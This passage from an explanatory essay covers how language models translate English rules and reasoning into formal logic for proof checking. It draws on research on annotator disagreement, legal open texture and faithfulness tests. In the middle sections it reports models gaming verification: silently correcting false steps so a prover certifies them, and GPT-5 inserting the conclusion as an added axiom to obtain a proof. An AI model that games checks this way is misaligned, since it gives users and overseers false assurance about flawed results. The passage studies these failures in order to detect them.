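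Ratings for a pair should cluster around one value if the disagreement is noise, but might form two clusters if readers understand the pair differently. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the second model gave substantial weight to a second curve, and where the two models differed, the extra curves usually improved the predictions. Collecting more ratings therefore wouldn't remove these disagreements, such as one over whether swatting something has to be forceful. The 20% may somewhat overstate how many pairs divide readers, because a lopsided spread of ratings can also need a second curve.

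An obvious explanation is that the raters had too little context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tried giving them more, showing raters two words, then two sentences containing them, then a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings went up, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. With a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled picnicking out, and a smaller group still thought it left the matter open. The researchers call this experiment exploratory, because longer texts are more tiring to judge. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than split them into clusters, and their measure of splitting also rose between words and sentences. (It hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs.)

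Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two popular collections, SNLI (based on image captions) and MNLI (based on many kinds of text). They chose pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. They screened workers with a test on near-unanimous pairs, and mixed more such pairs into the real work to catch those who stopped paying attention. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Those pairs make up about 4% and 5% of the full evaluation sets they came from, so most published labels are probably not in doubt.

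Some pairs had no majority even with 100 labels. In one pair, the text described a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. Fifty workers said it followed that the person was "falling to safety with the parachute", and fifty said the text left this open.

Liu and colleagues studied disagreement caused by ambiguity. Their collection has 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous, and language experts reworded each ambiguous pair once for every reading. Nine crowdworkers labelled the original pairs and then the reworded ones. Their agreement rose from 0.12 on the originals to 0.67 on the reworded pairs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of them said "John and Anna are not a couple" contradicts "John and Anna are married", and five said the text left it open. When the text said "married to each other", all nine said it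 was a contradiction.

The result suggests that people who disagree about an ambiguous sentence will mostly agree once someone tells them which reading is meant. That is encouraging for formalisation, because choosing a formula also chooses a reading. But an expert could write out separate readings for these pairs. That is harder with "swat", where the raters may have had no precise meaning in mind.

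### What current models do with unclear sentences

In 2023, GPT-4 produced acceptable readings for 32% of a sample of Liu and colleagues' ambiguous pairs, while the experts' own readings were acceptable for about 90%. Models have improved greatly since, but have improved little at predicting what a crowd will decide on contested pairs. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave the pairs with 100 labels to seven open-weight (downloadable) models that write out their reasoning before answering.

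| Agreement with the majority label | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in Nie and colleagues' 2020 test | 79% | 64% |
| Seven reasoning models, 2026 | 75–78% | 61–69% |
| Majority of a second panel of 100 people | 94% | 86% |

The comparison is rough, because the 2020 model had trained on over 900,000 pairs from the same two collections and the second human panel saw only a sample. The models also weren't the strongest available in 2026. Still, reasoning lowered the accuracy of five of the seven models on the MNLI pairs. Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning another model had written. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy on MNLI, but only 9% of the variation in how well the models' probabilities matched the spread of human opinion. The written reasoning seems to determine the model's answer but provide little information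 about how much people disagree.

A translator doesn't need to predict a crowd, but it does need to notice when a sentence has two readings. Whether models do so depends heavily on what they have to do:

- *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) asked models to find ambiguities that the researchers had planted. GPT-5.1 scored 0.878 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.956.
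- *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on context. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0.97 and 1.00, though the paper marks Opus as its "authoring model", which may have helped it.
- *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used ambiguous questions to a database. GPT-5.4 covered every reading for 16.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.5%. A model that the researchers had trained for the task managed 74.1%.

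These are different tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a model that can find an ambiguity when told to look for one may well not mention it while doing another task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports in its subtitle that models "recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions". Telling a model to be more alert to ambiguity may make it less accurate on clear sentences. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, could work out what clear pronouns referred to and could flag unclear ones, but couldn't do both well at once.

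A developer could have the model list the possible readings and write a formula for each. A solver can then search for a case where the formulas give different answers, as it could for the two readings of the leave policy, and the system can ask the customer about that case. This works only for readings the model listed.

### Why a majority is not a standard

Two of Nie and colleagues' pairs show a problem with treating majority labels as correct. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and 93 of 100 workers said it doesn't follow that she is listening to music. In the other, a man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and 94 of 100 said it does follow that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. Neither conclusion follows by the logician's definition, because people can wear headphones with nothing playing and can cock a pistol to test it or to frighten someone. The majority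 labels reflect what people take for granted, and the workers took more for granted about the pistols than about the headphones.

Researchers have argued about what should count as entailment since NLI began. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise definition that limited the role of background knowledge and kept entailment separate from implicature. Christopher Manning replied that the task should capture the inferences people make in practice, and most later datasets followed him. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also agree with him and conclude that models should predict the whole spread of people's judgements. This seems right for a chatbot that has to predict how readers will take a sentence. It is little help to a proof system, which can't use a spread of judgements as a premise.

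Keeping every annotator's judgement means keeping their mistakes too. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces disagreement to unclear guidelines and annotators' behaviour as well as to uncertain meaning. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect judgements on sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply what she began doing. Typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario.

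The objection to majority labels can go too far, however. Usage alone determines what "swat" means, so if speakers are divided over whether swatting is forceful, logic can't show that either side is wrong. But the disputed part can be stated as the premise "whoever swats something hits it forcefully". Together with that premise, but not alone, "she swatted the fly" entails that she hit it forcefully. Surveys can be evidence for or against the premise, but they aren't needed to establish the entailment.

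Tests of reasoning can also avoid meaning altogether. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on proofs whose symbols don't stand for anything, so a program can mark every answer without human judges. This is a clean way to test reasoning, but it leaves out questions that depend on what words mean, such as tax questions about homes and income.

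### When a court has to decide anyway

Crowdworkers can split evenly on whether one sentence implies another and leave the question unresolved, but a court has to decide its case even if the people who wrote the rule never thought about such a case.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*, a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. His example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but Hart thought it might not settle whether a child's electric toy car is banned. He reasoned that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully decided what they want. They may have decided that quiet in the park matters more than convenience for drivers, without ever weighing quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars. Somebody has to make that choice when the case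 comes up, because the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't determine it.

Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word can have a sharp boundary for every case so far and still have none for a new one. Lon Fuller, replying to an earlier version of Hart's argument in 1958, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the clear cases. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule is meant to keep it out. A formula that bans everything classified as a vehicle would ban the memorial.

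Some lawyers have proposed using language models to help with such questions. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over the installation of a trampoline. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in a Harvard law journal in January 2026, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers" and identify two gaps that supporters of such use would have to close.

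The *reliability gap* is that small changes to the prompt, the settings or the model can change the answer, often by enough to change who wins. The article compares this to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot. The *epistemic gap* is that even a perfectly stable answer might measure the wrong thing. Asking people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun is could give very stable results, but it would be a bad way to find the temperature. Supporters would need to show that a model's output matches how the relevant speakers understand the words.

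Closing one gap doesn't close the other. A developer could freeze a model and its settings so that it translated "landscaping" identically every time, but the translation might still be one that no court would accept. A proof checker closes the reliability gap for the derivation but closes neither gap in the translation. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the use of models with trademark surveys, which courts already accept. Trademark disputes are often about what consumers think, so counting opinions makes sense. In most disputes over a statute, judges also consider its purpose and earlier decisions, which counting readers' opinions doesn't capture.

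Markou (2026) makes a more radical claim in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a Cambridge working paper from June. He criticizes *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a legal order where practically every question has an immediate and just answer. Markou argues that such an order would be "no longer law". On his account, which draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, law sustains itself through argument, appeal and gradual revision, all of which take time. A system that continuously issued and updated its rulings would keep the vocabulary of rules and facts but lose that process. He doesn't claim that its decisions would be invalid or that computers can't apply rules.

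People who reject Luhmann's theory can reject this conclusion. Much of the argument is also about systems that predict rulings from past cases, so it applies less to encoded rules, which legislators can read and amend. But Markou also claims that automation moves discretion into choices about data, thresholds and exceptions, where the people affected can rarely challenge it. This claim doesn't depend on Luhmann's theory, and it applies just as well to encoded rules. He mentions Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights. The division was easy to get right, but under the law the debt depended on what the person actually earned each fortnight, which could vary widely for casual workers. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

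### Fixing one reading in advance

One reply is that the people who make or administer a rule can choose a reading before any case arises. In Catala, the French project that encodes tax and benefit rules, lawyers and programmers go through a statute together, article by article, and write the code for each article directly beneath its text. The lawyer can object to a reading while the programmer is still coding it. When the team encoded France's family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

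The language follows the way statutes state a general rule and then exceptions. Take section 121 of the US tax code, which the team also encoded. People who sell their home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, or up to $500,000 on a joint return if they meet further conditions. In Catala the lower limit is the general rule and the higher one is an exception. The program works as follows:

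1. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value.
2. If no exception applies but the conditions of the general rule hold, it uses the general value.
3. If two exceptions apply and nobody has said which takes priority, it reports a conflict.
4. If nothing applies, it reports that there is no value.

The last two outcomes are useful because they show the authors where the text, or their encoding of it, is incomplete.

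Choosing one reading of a sentence determines which formula the program applies, and everyone can see that formula. Whether the reading binds anyone else depends on who chose it. An employer can usually decide what its own leave policy means. A ministry can decide what its benefits calculator does, though a court may overrule the ministry. A start-up that encodes the US tax code has no such authority, so its formulas are predictions of what officials and judges will say.

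A fixed reading also leaves some questions to whoever enters the facts. Section 121 applies only to a "principal residence". If someone has two homes, this is normally the one where they spent most of the year, but the regulations also list other factors, such as where the person works and where their family lives. The program can't weigh these factors, so the person entering the facts has to do it and enter yes or no.

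Lawmakers could replace that judgement with a count, such as at least 183 nights a year in the home. Deciding whether a house qualified would then take only arithmetic. Suppose a nurse slept at her hospital for most of a year during an epidemic and then sold her house. The program counts 150 nights at home and denies the exclusion. It reports no conflict or missing value, because it treats her 150 nights like anyone else's. A person has to notice that lawmakers probably never considered a case like hers, and someone needs the power to make an exception.

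## Experiments on translating English into logic

Lawyers and programmers can agree on a formula for each article of a statute, but nobody does this for every question a customer types. In a system like Pramaana's, a language model translates the question into logic, a task called autoformalisation. The use of large language models for this task began with a 2022 paper by Yuhuai Wu and colleagues. Developers often check whether the formula compiles, meaning that it obeys the formal language's rules of grammar and type, and whether a prover can prove it, but neither test compares the formula with the original English.

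### Why no program can prove a translation faithful

A solver can compare two formulas by searching for a case where one is true and the other false, as with the two readings of the leave policy. To compare a formula with an English sentence, someone must first translate the sentence into logic, which is the very step being checked. Comparing the formula with a second translation shows only whether the two translations agree. If an expert writes the second one, the result depends on whether the expert translated correctly.

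The difficulty of translating English into logic is separate from the undecidability shown by the Church-Turing theorem, and restricting the logic to a decidable fragment doesn't remove it. A controlled language such as Attempto partly removes it, because a program can translate the language exactly using fixed rules, but the program can't check whether the writer intended the meaning those rules assign.

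Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, agree that there is "no executable bridge" between a sentence and a formula, yet they propose a certificate of faithfulness. A model writes statements that the sentence should imply or rule out, a model formalises them, and a prover tests the candidate formula against them. The certificate therefore depends on more translations of the kind it is supposed to check. Their definition of faithfulness also has a serious flaw, because it counts a formula as faithful if the background theory proves it equivalent to the formalisations that competent mathematicians would accept. A theory proves any two of its theorems equivalent, so "2 + 2 = 4" would be a faithful formalisation of Pythagoras' theorem.

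Proof can still expose some unfaithful translations. If a sentence is false and a prover proves its formula, something went wrong in between.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) built a test, *FaithformBench*, on this idea. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from maths solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it false but still plausible. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each statement and its negation. If the prover refutes the statement for a correct step, the translator introduced an error. If it proves the statement for a false step, the translator removed the error, which the researchers call *silent correction*.

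The test depends on the altered steps being false. Three models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human annotators agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

Translators lost the errors in several ways:

- A step said that 2 × 54 = 118. StepFun, a model trained for autoformalisation, wrote a theorem with the correct answer, 108.
- A step gave the length of a line as 12 units, when it was 13. GPT-5.2 wrote "12 = 12".
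- A step said that change equals the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation both the premise and the conclusion.
- A step concluded from 3ˣ = 5 that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the answer is 45. Kimina, another specialised model, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and everything follows from it.

Only the first case is a repair in the ordinary sense, but in all four the prover certified a formula that came from a false step.

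All four specialised translators did this at high rates. Goedel most reliably turned correct steps into provable formulas, and it also removed errors most often on the three harder of the four problem collections. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce provable Lean. When a simple program altered the steps instead, by changing a number or swapping an operator, the share of false steps that Goedel made provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those three collections. This may be because cruder errors are easier to notice and fix, though a few of the statements the program altered were still true.

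The four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) removed errors less often than the specialised models. They are much larger, and their prompt included an instruction not to correct mistakes and an example of a false sum translated as written. The paper doesn't give the prompts for the specialised models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the instruction.

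Silent correction defeats the purpose of checking someone's reasoning, though it may be harmless, or even welcome, to a mathematician who wants a true theorem. Suppose a chatbot calculates a bill in five steps and gets 2 × 54 = 118 in the third. The translator writes 108, the prover proves it, and the customer receives a bill based on 118 with every step marked as passed. The check misses the errors it was meant to catch, and the product looks better because more steps pass.

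The measured rates are lower bounds. The prover was a small model with two attempts at each statement, so it did not settle some cases. The test also can't detect a translation that changes the meaning but keeps the truth value. For example, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score.

### Valid proofs from altered premises

A model that has to formalise a set of premises and prove something from them can also obtain a valid proof by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, using 303 short logic problems in English. Each problem has some premises and a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain. They count an unfaithful formalisation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful one would not, regardless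 of why the model produced it.

When the models wrote the formalisation and the proof in one pass, the researchers found no systematic gaming. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. When the models chose the answer themselves, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. In other runs, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure when the requested answer was wrong. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge 124 wrong answers that had valid proofs, and it rated the formalisation unfaithful in 29 of them. The unfaithful share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it.

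The results were worse when one call to the model formalised the problem and a second had to prove the conclusion without changing the formalisation. GPT-5 added axioms (extra premises) in 107 of 909 runs, about 12%. In 59 of the 105 cases the judge classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first call. Across the two models and two sets of problems, the accuracy of "true" and "false" answers fell to 71–91%.

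One problem shows both behaviours. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule connecting winning in a place with winning at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", despite having a valid proof. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which matches the dataset's label, and the judge didn't flag the translation.

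Developers can easily stop GPT-5's behaviour by using an ordinary program to compare the axioms before and after the proof and reject any additions. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is harder to deal with because the formal text doesn't show that there was a choice between readings, though the model's reading is probably the one most people would choose. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. Some of the correct answers may also depend on unfaithful formalisations, but the researchers checked only a sample of them.

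### Translating there and back

A developer without a reference formula can try translating in a circle. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's wildlife code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

1. The model translates the rule into a formula.
2. A fresh call, which doesn't see the rule, translates the formula back into English.
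3. Another fresh call translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a case where the two formulas differ. If none exists, the rule passes.

At first, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. When a rule failed, the model judged which translation was wrong and redid it, for up to three rounds. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 almost always judged the first translation to be the wrong one. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT-5.2, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

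These rates measure how often the two formulas matched, not how often the first formula was correct. The solver compares only the formulas, without checking either against the original rule. Suppose a policy grants leave to staff who have worked for a year and are not on probation, and the first translation drops the probation condition. The English written from that formula will omit the condition, and so will the second formula, so the rule will pass. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions get through. In Claude's runs, most of the diagnoses also left the first formula unchanged, since only 25% of those for traffic rules and 32% of those for wildlife rules attributed the error to the first translation.

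Passing the solver's check might still be indirect evidence of a faithful translation, because a rule that is hard to translate in one step is probably hard to translate in the others. To test this, the researchers used BART to compare each original rule with the English from step 2. BART is an older language model, trained here on MNLI, one of the collections that Nie and colleagues partly relabelled. A rule "drifts" if BART classes the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, rules that failed the solver's check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. About 16% of the passing rules also drifted.

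Drift is a model's judgement about the English from step 2, not the formula, so a bad translation in that step can cause both drift and a failed check even if the first formula is perfect. A small human check avoids this problem. One of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. If passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in five. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at a rule again, but most formulas that fail seem to be fine.

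### What agreement is worth

A more direct use of agreement is to translate the same sentence several times and accept the formula only if all the versions are equivalent. Amazon's checking service uses a modified form of this method. The method helps less if the translators make the same mistakes.

Suppose three translators each get 10% of sentences wrong, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on

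0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of sentences. The system accepts a wrong formula only if all three are wrong in the same way, so it does this at most 0.1% of the time. In exchange it has to abstain fairly often. All three are right on 0.9³, or about 73%, of sentences, and on nearly all of the rest they disagree.

If all three translators mistranslate the same 10% of sentences in the same way, they always agree, and the system accepts a wrong formula 10% of the time, as it would with one translator.

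Real translators are probably somewhere in between. Let s be the proportion of sentences that mislead all three in the same way, and on the rest, let each translator err independently with probability e. Each translator is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so s + (1 − s)e = 0.1. All three are wrong with probability s + (1 − s)e³.

| Share of each translator's errors common to all three | s | e | All three wrong |
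|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If only a tenth of the errors are shared, the three translators are all wrong about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding more translators that share those errors barely helps, because the chance that all of them are wrong can't fall below s, the rate of shared errors.

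A developer can't work out s from how often the translators agree. Translators that agree on every sentence may always be right, or may all be wrong about the same 10% of sentences. To estimate s, someone has to compare a sample of the formulas the translators agree on with the original English.

Some translation errors look random. Kim and colleagues found that "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. When they separated formalising from proving, a model gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61–72% of the problems. Repeating the translation would expose many such errors, though it would also flag sentences with several right readings, where each formula may be faithful. But if a model counts temp months towards parental leave because most policies in its training text do, it will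 probably count them every time, and another company's model trained on similar text may do the same. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Amrollahi and colleagues measured how many errors translators share.

### Comparing the two texts in English

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also translates the formal text back into English, but compares the result with the original requirement. One model describes what the formal text guarantees without seeing the requirement, because reading "sort a list" first would bias it toward interpreting the formal text as a description of sorting. A second model then judges whether the two English texts state the same guarantee.

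In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal text, written in Dafny, a language for verified programs, instead requires removing the last element. Dafny can verify a program that does this, because it matches the formal text. The blind description mentioned "all elements except the last one", and the judge spotted the mismatch.

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal text in one of four formal languages. They or earlier researchers had deliberately introduced errors into many of the pairs. A judge could do well just by spotting edited texts, so about a third of the pairs contain edits that preserve the meaning, such as adding "and true". The score below is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every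 row.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the requirement and the formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind description, then comparison | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement over the second row comes from accepting more faithful pairs. On Lean, the share of unfaithful pairs that the method caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, which makes it worse for anyone who relies on the check to stop wrong answers. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored 92–96% in a single call with the list, and a version of the two-step method changed that by less than a point.

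It is also unclear how well the results apply to mistakes that translators make on their own. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than four in five of the unfaithful texts state the opposite of the original, which is easy to catch. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Xuejun Yu and colleagues, in *Mathesis* (2025), which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that comparison, the method that translates back into English did worse than a judge shown both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

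### Meaning that lies outside the sentence

These tests mostly treat a sentence as if it contained its whole meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook in which the meaning depends on earlier text. A theorem mentions a space V without specifying what kind of numbers it uses, but the author explains earlier in the book that they may be real or complex. A published formalisation covered only the complex case, and the theorem's wording alone doesn't show that this is too narrow.

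The dataset contains 460 pairs of an informal statement and its Lean version, with the relevant context. In 296 of them, the Lean version is unfaithful. Experts linked each phrase to the matching piece of Lean and marked whether the two agree. Eight models then did the same task. The best was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. It scored 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of defects a model finds with the share of its reported defects that are real. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The task is harder than giving one verdict per pair, as in claimcheck, and a model loses credit for marking too wide a passage.

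In a second test the researchers withheld the informal context. In 85 items this made it impossible to tell whether the Lean version was faithful. Astra, again the best model, recognised this in 28.2% of them. Models often gave a definite verdict that the available text couldn't support.

Legal rules depend on context in the same way. A statute may define "vehicle" in one section and suspend a duty in another, but Amrollahi and colleagues translated each Texas rule on its own. They suggest giving the model a cluster of connected rules at once. That should help with definitions the statute contains, though the model would have more text to process and could miss more.

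### What a human reviewer can catch

People who read the formal text find errors that verifiers do not detect. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues built a 2025 benchmark for verified programs and read its specifications by hand. According to Amster and colleagues, Bursuc's team found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and another sixth were badly translated. A reviewer who knows the notation can see a missing condition, a wrong number or an extra axiom in a short formula. In the Tokyo problem, a reviewer would probably notice that DeepSeek-R1's premise was identical to its conclusion.

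Errors in what the symbols mean are much harder to see. One false step in FaithformBench claimed that

1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3))

although (n + 2)(n + 3) is n² + 5n + 6. Qwen Plus copied the equation exactly but declared n to be a natural number. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it drops the remainder, so both sides equal 0 and the false equation becomes provable. A reviewer who compared the formula with the sentence symbol by symbol would find no difference.

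Experts also miss ordinary errors. The formalisation that covered only complex numbers came from ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, and other experts later corrected it. Kim and colleagues found that seven of the 203 problems they took from another curated collection had contradictory premises. In one, James both works and doesn't work in the lab. A solver can often find such contradictions automatically, so reviewers can concentrate on meaning.

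Careful review is slow. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating the material for Feng and colleagues, or roughly two to three hours per item if they worked full time. The vocabulary for the Texas codes has close to 200 predicates, and a reviewer can't understand a formula without knowing what its predicates cover. Reviewers might follow claimcheck's order and write down what a formula guarantees before rereading the policy. Lawyers who can't read logic can review outcomes instead. If the system grants parental leave to someone with 8 months of temporary work and 6 months of permanent work, a lawyer can object without seeing the formula. Reviewing outcomes exposes only the errors that affect the chosen cases.

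A company can put this effort into its rulebook, which it translates once, but it can't have an expert check the translation of every customer's message. Suppose a lawyer has approved the formula that counts only permanent months, and Sam writes, "I've been here for 14 months." If the model records 14 permanent months, a valid proof that Sam gets the leave follows from the approved formula, but it relies on a mistranslation of Sam's message that the lawyer never saw.

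## Tests of systems that translate, prove and answer

Developers can run a whole system on questions with known answers and count its mistakes, even though nobody can review every customer's message before the system answers it. In most of the systems that researchers have tested this way, a language model translates the question into logic, a solver derives the answer, and a model or a fixed template reports it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) finds this design in research prototypes and in commercial policy checks, and points out that a correct translation and an incorrect one can produce the same solver verdict. Developers therefore need other evidence that the translation is correct, and they have tried several ways of getting it.

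*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the design, had a model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times, ran a theorem prover on every translation, and took the most common result (true, false or uncertain) as the answer. With GPT-4, it scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles, but 72.5% on FOLIO, a set written by experts. GPT-4 reasoning in plain English scored 75.3% on FOLIO.

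### Trying a translation on examples

A vote can't expose a mistake that most of the translations share. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, IJCAI 2025) presents a method called Semantic Self-Verification, which instead tests each translation on particular cases, as pupils might check an equation they've written for a word problem.

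One example comes from a US law school admission test. Six technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and one condition is that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The model translates this condition into a formula, then writes one case that the condition allows (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that it rules out (both repair televisions). The model translates these cases too, and the solver checks that the first is consistent with the formula and that the second contradicts it.

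Suppose the model mistakenly wrote that there is *some* type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair. The case where both repair televisions is consistent with that formula, because there could still be another type, such as radios, that they don't both repair, so the check fails. The system can then have the model correct the formula, or start again with more random settings. It marks an answer as verified once every condition in one version passes.

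These are the results with GPT-4:

| Problems | Correct, all answers | Share marked as verified | Correct, verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school test | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| Putting objects in order | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| Deductions about fictional characters | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling traced every error among the verified answers to a wrong label in the dataset, and with those labels corrected, all five figures in the last column are 100%. For the law school test, they confirmed the corrections against the original answer key. But only 50 problems in that test, or 21.7%, had verified answers, and a system with a true error rate of nearly 6% would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 50 right. The five sets together had about 1,000 verified answers, which is much stronger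 evidence, though more than three quarters of them were for computer-generated puzzles.

With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the system verified at most 16% of the answers in any set and none in two sets. Five wrong answers passed verification. In one, the formula used a single predicate for "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind", and neither example distinguished the two. In another, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as its opposite in both the formula and the example. Both GPT models are several generations old. With the weaker one, the system mostly verified fewer answers rather than getting more of the verified ones wrong, so it would probably verify more with a current model.

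The method would do little for Sam, who has 8 months of temporary work and 6 months of permanent work. A model asked for examples of the leave policy might well give an employee with 14 permanent months who may take leave and one with 3 who may not. Both readings of the policy fit these examples, so only an example with temporary months would distinguish them, and a model that generated one would already have detected the ambiguity.

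### How Amazon turns a policy into a formal model

Amazon has published much more about its commercial system than Pramaana or Midas has about theirs. The product is called Automated Reasoning checks, and it tests a chatbot's answers against a company's own written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Amazon, describe and evaluate it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The paper revises one that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title.

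A company first uploads its policy, and the software builds a *policy model*:

1. It splits the document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the rule-like statements in each passage and writes them as variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. If the syntax is wrong, the error goes back to the model for repair.
3. The software combines the passages and merges variables with similar descriptions.

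The merging is necessary because two passages may use different names for the same thing, but it could also combine different things that have similar descriptions, such as months worked as a temp and months worked as a permanent employee.

The company's experts can then review the result, though this is optional. They can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English generated from fixed templates, so another model doesn't have to paraphrase them. The software warns about contradictory rules and unused variables. The experts can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate scenarios for them to judge. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, an Amazon Web Services page, describes a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the statements in the document that support it. Reviewing everything may still be unrealistic for a large policy. One 274-page document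 produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

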